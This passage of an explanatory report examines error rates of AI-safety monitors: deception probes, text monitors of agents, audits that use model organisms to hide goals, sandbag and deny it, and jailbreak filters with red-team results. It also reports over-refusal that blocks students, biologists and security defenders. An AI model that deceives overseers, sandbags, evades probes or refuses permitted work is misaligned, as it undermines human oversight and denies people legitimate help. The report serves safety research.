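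These episodes therefore show how many days it can take to act on an alarm, and a false alarm could take just as many. That time might not be entirely wasted, since the same search for weaknesses would have found the same flaws even if the alarm had been a mistake. The net harm of a false alarm is the harm from the delay plus the effort of the investigation, minus the value of anything useful the investigation finds.

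False alarms can also lead staff to ignore alarms. Under OpenAI's August rules, its most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. One false alert a week would be a minor nuisance, but twenty a day, at half an hour each, would take ten hours of each team's time, and people would probably start dismissing alerts after a glance.

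False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold if they lead staff to dismiss correct flags. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold and the detector's miss rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the extra false alarms lead staff to dismiss 10% of the correct flags. The overall miss rate is then about 11%, up from 5%. The simple cost formula leaves out this effect because it weights every false positive equally, however many there are. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running internal model "deliberately conservative" and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions for users.

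A delay also does more harm if a less careful developer uses the time to get ahead. No 2026 event provides a figure for this added harm. It would be smaller if competitors paused together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to build tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries.

### Should developers accept many false alarms?

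Developers audit few models, so even a high false-positive rate produces few false alarms. If a company audits ten models a year and flags half of them, it must pay for five investigations. At $15 million each, the top of the experts' range for the Hugging Face investigation, they would cost $75 million a year. If a flagged model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and an investigation would reliably find the problem, investigating is worthwhile when a miss would do more than $1.5 billion of harm. Suppose the investigation also delays the release by two weeks, at an invented cost of $1 billion. The threshold then rises to about $100 billion of harm, but a catastrophe that killed millions of people would still be far worse than that.

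A false alarm mostly harms the developer, but much of the harm from a miss falls on others. In 2026, those harmed by misses included Hugging Face, the Australian government and the users whose images ended up on public websites. A developer that counts only its own losses will tolerate too many misses, so governments have a reason to press for a lower threshold than companies would choose.

The argument against tolerating many false alarms is that organisations may start to ignore or avoid them. In the worked example, only about 2% of the auditor's flags are correct. A team that has investigated 50 flags and found nothing may treat the next one as a formality. Managers may also cut testing to release models sooner, or have a model retrained until it passes. The delays from false alarms then fall mainly on the developers who test most honestly.

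A pause can also hold up safety research, which increasingly depends on the same models. In August, many of OpenAI's research tasks were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. It gave priority to safety and alignment work, which suggests that some of that work had stopped too. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a long pause might weaken its defences.

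These objections are much stronger when a flag stops a release than when it only leads to another test. If the second test takes two days and the release can go ahead on schedule, competitors gain nothing and managers have little reason to avoid testing. A high false-positive rate is therefore reasonable for the first test. Pauses and cancellations need stronger evidence, partly so that staff continue to take them seriously.

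### If a catastrophe would be bad enough, why not flag every model?

The harm from a catastrophe has no obvious upper limit, and as it grows the threshold falls towards zero. The table shows the effect for the example detector when 1% of models are misaligned.

| One miss is as bad as | Aligned models flagged | Aligned models cleared, out of ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 false positives | 52% | About five a year |
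| 1 million | 94% | About one every two years |
| 100 million | 99.9% | About one a century |

A missed misaligned model can easily be counted as millions of times worse than a false alarm. If a miss killed all eight billion people, and each life were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, or 80 million times the cost of a false alarm that caused a $1 billion delay. An audit based on such a ratio could be so strict that it cleared only one aligned model a century. This would in effect be a ban on releasing models, and testing them would add almost nothing.

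A more careful estimate of K removes part of the problem. Most misaligned models would not kill everyone, so K should be the average harm across all misaligned models that might pass. If one in a thousand would cause human extinction, the ratio falls from 80 million to 80,000 and the auditor flags 77% of aligned models. But the objection returns if someone also counts the loss of all future generations, because they can then raise K by any factor they like.

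One reply is to cap the miss rate using the Neyman-Pearson rule, which doesn't require K. If the developer accepts a 1% miss rate, the example detector flags 25% of aligned models, however bad a catastrophe would be. But at a base rate of 1%, that cap is the best choice only if a miss is about 1,200 times as bad as a false positive. Someone who thinks the true ratio is 100 million has no reason to accept it. The cap is a workable compromise, but it doesn't refute the objection.

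A better reply is that delay may carry a catastrophic risk of its own. A less careful developer might take the lead, or a defence against some other danger might arrive too late. Suppose that delaying a model raises the probability of an equally bad catastrophe by δ. Let p be the probability that the model is misaligned, and assume that flagging a misaligned model prevents the harm. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of p × K, while flagging it costs D + δ × K. Flagging is worthwhile when

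p ≥ D / K + δ

As K grows, the threshold now falls toward δ rather than zero, because the catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison. If K is very large and δ is 0.1%, the example auditor flags 23% of aligned models and misses 1.2% of misaligned ones. If δ is instead 1%, the same as the base rate, both error rates are 6.7%.

This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the threshold depend on δ, which nobody has measured. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate δ, since a high value justifies releasing their own models. δ could even be negative. OpenAI used the September pause to repair flaws that agents could have exploited, so that delay may have made a catastrophe less likely. If δ is zero or negative, the formula still implies flagging every model when K is large enough. That may be the right conclusion, since a developer should wait if waiting is safe and releasing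 might cause extinction.

A third reply is to make the first response to a flag use few resources and cause little disruption. This alone makes the formula recommend even more flags, because each false positive does less harm relative to a miss, but the developer can handle them. OpenAI's new monitoring works this way. Classifiers that read the model's activations run on every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which can alert people. The monitor for the long-running internal model can pause a session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false.

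If the best threshold at the first stage would flag every model, the developer may as well drop that test and give every model the second one. Eventually someone has to decide whether to release the model, and a false positive at that point again has serious consequences. First responses that use few resources reduce the number of models that reach this decision and improve the evidence about them, but the developer still needs an estimate of δ to decide.

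### How much misalignment risk do developers say they will accept?

Developers have mostly described their tolerance in words rather than numbers. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". Google DeepMind planned for its governance councils to review the response once a model reached an alert threshold. At OpenAI, an advisory group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. These procedures determine who decides what risk is acceptable but set no limit on it. The research paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly takes "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk".

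OpenAI published a further policy in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. It covers released models, and it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's statements about particular models are also qualitative. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. For the long-running internal model, OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with new safeguards. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were of low severity,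 but it gave neither a miss rate nor a false-positive rate. Its August announcement states how much computing the new monitoring uses and the time limits for responding to an alert, but gives no error rates.

The 95% figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 measures how well the model recognises real use, not how often the assessment would pass a misaligned model or flag an aligned one.

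OpenAI's 30-minute rule implies roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If "conclusively" means 99% certain, the teams should pause an activity whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the flag is correct, which is the best policy if a miss is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. The rule covers only the most urgent alerts, and the pause can end as soon as the teams have checked the flag. Cancelling a release is much more disruptive, so the same ratio would not apply to it.

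## How often do current methods miss deception or flag honest models?

Developers publish few error rates for their own monitoring, but researchers have measured error rates on test models. Some detectors classify single statements, others classify an agent's actions, and some audits assess a whole model. In one demanding test, the best probes caught roughly half to three-quarters of an agent's bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate. Auditors have done much worse at separating flawed models from clean ones.

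### A linear probe at a 1% false-positive rate

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published the best-known result in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by giving the model simple statements of fact with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was true. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens.

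One research team set a deception probe's threshold so that 1% of harmless chat responses would exceed it, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute. They could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which took the threshold from the scores of single tokens pooled across all the harmless responses. When they used one average score per response, as the method describes, the same probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive responses, so the miss rate rose from at most 4% to about 27%. The corrected threshold must be higher, since fewer lies exceed it, which means the original one had flagged more than 1% of harmless responses.

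The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to ordinary chat. Natarajan and colleagues describe later work in which probes of this design often flagged fiction and role-play as deception. A developer whose users write many stories would therefore see a higher rate.

Detection depends just as much on the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes of the same design on ten sets of responses, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The default probe scored an AUROC of 0.984 when the model had plain instructions to lie, but 0.374 when pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

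They also trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, compared with only 2.7% for the choice of layer.

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| The single best probe on a validation sample | 0.721 |
| The best match for each dataset | 0.797 |

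The last row is optimistic because the researchers picked each match after seeing the results. They report no detection rates at a fixed threshold, but assuming normal distributions, as in the worked example, allows a rough estimate. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.689 would catch about 5% of lies, and one with 0.797 would catch about 12%.

The activations contain much more information than these probes used. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest of that dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The difficulty is building a probe that also recognises kinds of deception it was not trained on.

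### Probes that watch an agent's actions

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to solve this with more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. These include existing honesty tests with an added follow-up question, games in which models deceive one another, and conversations in which an assistant misreports what a tool returned.

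They trained four kinds of probe. Two read a single token at each of six layers, and two read all the tokens of the final exchange and combine the layers. They tested the probes on agents running on several open-weight models, the largest being Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a collection of environments for testing agents. Each agent made 700 runs, half with only an honest task and half with added instructions to complete a hidden side task. The probe evaluates one step at a time. The agent's first step towards the side task and every step after it count as bad, and all other steps count as harmless.

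The researchers compared the probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's messages and tool calls, but not its private reasoning, and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor 0.977. The table gives the share of bad steps caught at false-positive limits of 1%, 2% and 5% by the probe that did best at the 1% limit and by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as a text monitor.

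| Agent | Probe, 1% | Probe, 2% | Probe, 5% | Text monitor, 1% | Text monitor, 2% | Text monitor, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 60.3% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% | 0% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% | 65.1% | 75.1% | 92.0% |

The zeros arise because the text monitor often gives the maximum score. For some agents, more than 1% of harmless steps scored 100 or were blocked by the monitor's provider, which the researchers counted as 100. No threshold can separate steps with the same score, so an operator who insisted on a 1% cap would have to switch this monitor off.

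With the false-positive rate capped at 5%, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught more bad steps than Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe on two of the three agents. Their conclusion that the probes outperformed every text monitor therefore doesn't hold at every threshold, so a developer should choose its false-positive rate before choosing a detector.

Provider blocks affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 even more. Anthropic's misuse filters stopped it from scoring 3,434 of the Qwen agent's 21,720 steps, including about half of the bad steps and 5% of the harmless ones. If a blocked step counts as a flag, Opus 5.5 cannot have a false-positive rate much below 5% as a misalignment monitor.

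The researchers ran a second test on 628 tasks from BashArena. On the same steps by the Qwen agent, one of the larger probes and Claude Haiku 5.5 had similar AUROCs (0.980 and 0.976), but at a 1% false-positive rate the probe caught 73% of bad steps and Haiku caught 35%. The probe caught 66% on Nemotron-3 Ultra and 92% on Kimi K3.

Detection also improves with the size of the monitored model, up to a point. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe caught only 14% of bad steps by the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 2 billion parameters, and about 75% of those by the 27-billion-parameter version. Larger versions brought no further gain. AUROC kept rising with more training data, up to the full collection.

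The researchers set the thresholds for all these figures on the same harmless steps they tested, so the false-positive rate is 1% by construction and could differ on new tasks. The detection rates may also understate how many bad runs a probe would catch. Every step after an agent starts its side task counts as bad, even if that step does nothing wrong, and a single flag during a run could be enough to alert someone.

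The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* missed most bad runs at a 1% false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* replayed recorded runs by Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations. It had no access to Gemini's own activations, which may account for some of the misses. At a 2% false-positive rate per turn, the falsification probe caught 56.8% of bad runs, while a detector that also looked for concealment and evasive answers caught only 35.9%.

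### Denials of a hidden goal

An agent's actions can reveal its deception even to someone who reads only the text. Cooney and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a model denies a hidden behaviour and the denial contains no clue. They built 13 model organisms of seven types from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type invents academic citations, and another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. Each reasons privately about its behaviour and denies it when asked.

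The researchers asked each organism about the behaviour it had and about others it did not have, so some denials were lies and some were honest. The detectors judged each answer. Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the researchers set the probes' thresholds to flag the highest-scoring 1% of ordinary chat responses.

The results are in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies that the detector catches and the share of honest statements that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, the researchers tested the detectors on the original Qwen models, which they instructed to lie about trivia.

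| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

If the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would catch about 5% of the lies, and one with 0.65 would catch about 31%. The first two detectors have the same AUROC, so the difference between them comes largely from where their thresholds fell. A threshold based on ordinary chat was badly placed for questions about hidden goals. An auditor could move it, but only with answers from the suspect model that were known to be honest.

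A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the organisms' private reasoning, did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured this detector because the researchers had built the organisms from transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The researchers conclude that no current lie detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the test four months later on seven of these organisms and one of their own, and got much better results. For each organism, they trained one of their larger probes on its activations. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two organisms that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at mathematics. The median was 0.908.

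Two model organisms issued the same denial, one falsely and one truthfully. With a threshold applied, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Better probes may not fully explain the improvement. A much simpler method reached a median AUROC of 0.913 without a probe. It asks the model whether it told the truth and compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". The test also left out unclear cases. It kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's private reasoning, and only honest denials that the same monitor passed. The probe did not read this reasoning. An auditor would also have to judge the cases that the test left out.

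The researchers also ran a test on politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China often answer falsely. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, but the same caution applies because the researchers again used only answers that another AI had judged either almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful.

The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves shows how a probe can be right about a statement and still mislead an auditor about the model. When the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the organism steers users who ask about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, and it denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With a free user, the organism behaves normally but gives the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials at the same false-positive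 rate, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal while it is talking to a free user. If so, the probe was right not to flag the denials, but an auditor who had tested the model only as a free user would have cleared a flawed model.

### Models that learn to lie for a reward

Most of these model organisms learned to lie by imitating examples. A model could also learn to lie because it was rewarded for lying in training, and a probe can fail badly on such a model even if it works perfectly on honest answers.

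In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on a game. The prompt contains a secret, either 0 or 1, and the model earns points for telling an ally the true value and a rival the false one. After training, the model lied to the rival in every test. Jayabahu then trained a probe on conversations with the ally to read the true value from the activations.

On conversations with the rival, this probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. It ranked the cases in almost exactly the wrong order, so its readings tended to match the model's lies. An auditor who checked the model's statements against the probe would pass nearly every lie.

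The probe fails because it was trained only on conversations with an ally, where the true value and the required answer are always the same, so it could have learned to read either one. With a rival the two are opposites, and a probe that has learned the required answer will report the lie. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true value, although the first probe's low score could easily have been taken as evidence that they didn't.

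The same reversal appeared in models that had only been told to deceive rivals, without reward training, with an AUROC of 0.015 for Gemma and 0.019 for a Qwen model. It did not appear in two reward-trained models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was.

Checking the probe on honest answers does not reveal the problem. In one case, two probes were perfect on conversations with the ally but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on conversations with the rival. The remedy is to include lies in the training data, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. This should make their probes less vulnerable, but an auditor rarely has verified lies from the model under inspection.

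Jayabahu's game is very simple, with a single-character answer and a secret stated in the prompt. The game shows that a probe can make lies look like truths, but not how often this would happen with a real model.

### Audits of whole models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of whether auditors can discover a model's hidden goal using any combination of the tools available to them. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to deny having this goal. Three of four teams of auditors discovered it. The test included no model without a hidden goal, so it could not measure false positives.

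The benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues also has no clean models. White-box tools gave its AI investigator no overall advantage. Naming a planted behaviour is harder than deciding that something is wrong, so the results do not directly give a miss rate for a pass-or-fail audit.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models as well as models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of capabilities. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. The teams first played a trial game with simple models. In the final game, the first team tried hard to mislead the auditors, who had 160 person-hours before they were allowed to train the models and another 80 afterwards.

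| Audit | Flawed models | Flawed models found | Clean models | Clean models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 1, by three of four teams | None | Not measurable |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | Varies with the tools | None | Not measurable |
| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Final game, without training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Final game, with training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

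After the first phase of the final game, the auditors concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. It had learned to imitate a weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in its answers.

The auditors found suspicious behaviour in the clean models. One of these, Yew, was a copy of a small model that they had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They thought Yew was 95% likely to be sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

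Deception probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on the scores. They had some reason for doubt, because another clean model, Baobab, repeatedly set off the probes with its harmless habit of using double negatives, as the team preparing the models had planned.

The auditors got better evidence by training a model on one correct answer and checking whether its score on the whole test rose sharply, which would suggest that it had been hiding its ability. This exposed Cedar, but the training also raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by ten percentage points, and the auditors continued to accuse Baobab. They ran out of time to try the method on Yew, or on the one task where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. Later analysis suggests that they would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak.

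The rules may have added to the false accusations. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every clean model. Taylor and colleagues think this probably led the auditors to exaggerate their confidence. They also say ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

### Would these detectors be good enough for the three uses?

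In the worked example, the detector's average scores for bad and harmless cases were 3 standard deviations apart. If other detectors' scores also follow normal distributions with equal spread, we can convert their published results to the same scale. The best probe on the Qwen agent, with 73% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, has a separation of about 2.9 standard deviations, as does the corrected Goldowsky-Dill probe. The best probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra has a separation of 2.2. The median AUROC of Hollinsworth and colleagues on hidden goals corresponds to 1.9, and the results of Cooney and colleagues' best probes on trained lies correspond to about 1.

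The next table applies the worked example's base rates and costs to detectors of this quality, using the best threshold for each.

| Distance | Alignment audit: aligned models flagged | Misuse filter: harmful exchanges missed | Treaty inspection: violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 23% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 84% | 48% | 83% |
| 1.9 | 93% | 60% | 92% |
| 1 | Nearly all | 96% | Nearly all |

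These figures are rough because the studies measured errors on steps and statements, not on models, users' requests or states' declarations. Test models may also be easier or harder to detect than naturally misaligned ones.

The best results for agents come close to the 23% miss rate at a 1.2% false-positive rate that the misuse filter needs. But the probes behind those results are meant to detect deception by a model, while the filter has to recognise harmful requests from users.

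The treaty inspector needs a false-positive rate of 0.13%. None of these studies reports detection at a false-positive rate below 1%, and a 1% rate would produce almost eight times as many false accusations. The row for a distance of 3 therefore relies on the scores following the assumed distribution far into the tail, where nobody has published a measurement.

For the alignment audit, the sandbagging game's accusations against three clean models would be tolerable if they led only to further tests, since the auditor in the worked example flags half of all aligned models anyway. Wrongly clearing Cedar is the serious error, because that auditor should miss only about one misaligned model in 800.

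The auditors had put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at 25%. Two of the five models in the game were flawed, compared with an assumed 1% of models in the worked example. Adjusting for this difference reduces the 25% to about 0.5%, which is still 50 times the worked example's threshold of 0.01%. An auditor who applied that threshold to the same evidence would have flagged Cedar, but also the other four models.

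## How many false refusals can a misuse filter afford?

A popular chatbot handles so many exchanges that even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false refusals. At its best threshold, the detector in the worked example would wrongly block about 1.2% of harmless exchanges. Anthropic's published figures for two generations of its filter are much lower, at 0.38% and 0.05%.

| Harmless exchanges blocked | Per million | Per day, at 100 million a day |
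|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | about 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 380,000 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 50,000 |

### The first constitutional classifiers

Developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get round this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a second defence, outside the model. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. It used Claude to generate many example requests and answers from these rules, then trained two classifiers on them, one to check requests and the other to check answers. It also added harmless queries to the training data to limit over-refusal.

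In the first test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal increase is uncertain because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant.

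In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, making over 300,000 attempts in about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service would be, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and the company didn't update the filter during the week.

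### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. The system judges each answer together with the request that led to it and works in two stages.

The first stage is a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. It scores every token as Claude writes, so there are many chances for a false positive, and one stray high score could cut off a long, harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training and used a running average in deployment.

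If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. More than 99% of the probe's flags therefore never affect the user, and checking each one takes little computing power. The whole system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

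The researchers compared classifier designs by setting thresholds so that each design would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Without this common cap, which follows the Neyman-Pearson rule, a design could look more secure simply because it refused more.

Red-teamers, who are paid to look for weaknesses, then attacked each system. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

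| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

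The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the filter scored live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic presents it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the improvement appears smaller in the table. The older design refused 0.073% of live traffic in the 2026 comparison, so the reduction is closer to a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

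The clearest gain is in computing, since the final design adds only 3.5% as much computation as the older one did. The gain in security is less certain because it depends on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Paid red-teamers can also miss jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

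### What a flag rate leaves out

Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the researchers define it as the share of all queries that the filter flags, and some of those flags are correct. At that rate, the filter flags 500 of every million queries. Suppose it catches every harmful query. If 10 in a million are harmful, 490 of the flags are false, and the false-positive rate is 0.049%. If 200 are harmful, 300 of the flags are false, and the false-positive rate is 0.03%. The flag rate is therefore roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't measure misses, since a filter that flagged 500 of every million queries at random would have the same flag rate.

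False positives also fall unevenly across topics, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. If 1% of exchanges are about biology and all 500 false refusals are among them, the filter refuses 5% of harmless biology questions, a hundred times the average rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

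Users can't report false positives they can't see. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden restriction on requests about developing advanced language models, which it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers (Fortune, 2026).

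### Who bears the false refusals?

Fable 5 also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose this because it had not yet built a more precise filter and would otherwise have had to delay the model by weeks or months. The block affected students, doctors with clinical questions, and patients who wanted help with lab results or symptoms. In June, a pseudonymous blogger, seconds0, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the model. The filter blocked 43, including every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology. The test was small, and the filter has since changed.

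In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks about 85% fewer biology requests. Most health and educational questions get through. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use the model for their work as a result.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models from several companies respond to biologists. It used 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe the same task, but one uses a protein from a harmless human source, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a source under the strictest controls, such as a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95%.

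The models that refused most often were not the best at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. The researchers scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless proteins from its rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, scored highest, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the most dangerous requests. Even those requests describe legitimate research, so some refusals of them may be errors too. A refusal is especially disruptive when a model is running a long series of design steps, because the whole series stops.

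Security workers have a similar problem, since they use the same words as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how three models from 2024 handled 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a US competition. All the work was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for making systems more secure. The models refused students more often when they said they had permission than when they didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. These refusals came from the models themselves, so the rates don't apply to the separate filters of 2026.

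False refusals still happen. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July 2026 attack on the company, they asked leading models to help analyse the attackers' commands, but the models refused, according to the SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems. The team had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

### An attacker can try again

A legitimate user may give up after one refusal, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability m, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

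1 − (1 − m)^n

| Attempts | If 4.4% of attempts succeed | If 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 36% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent. A hundred versions of a method that doesn't work may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The operator can also respond before the hundredth attempt, for example by investigating accounts that repeatedly set off the filter.

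Red-teamers testing the 2026 system each made about 114 attempts an hour on average. At that pace, and at the measured rate of one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 attempts, ten people working 40 hours a week would have about a 21% chance of finding one in the first week and a 60% chance within four weeks. At the older design's vulnerability rate, the chance in the first week would be 57%.

Once someone finds a method that works, other people can copy it, and for them the filter's miss rate is close to 100% until the developer fixes the weakness. In the 2025 demonstration, one universal jailbreak got answers to all eight questions, although one success in over 300,000 attempts would be a very low miss rate per query. Operators therefore need to know the miss rate, how long it takes to find a working method, and how long it takes to fix the weakness.

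Anthropic has proposed a scale that takes this into account when rating the severity of jailbreaks used for hacking. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for ease of access. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale.

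### Weapons, hacking and ordinary harms

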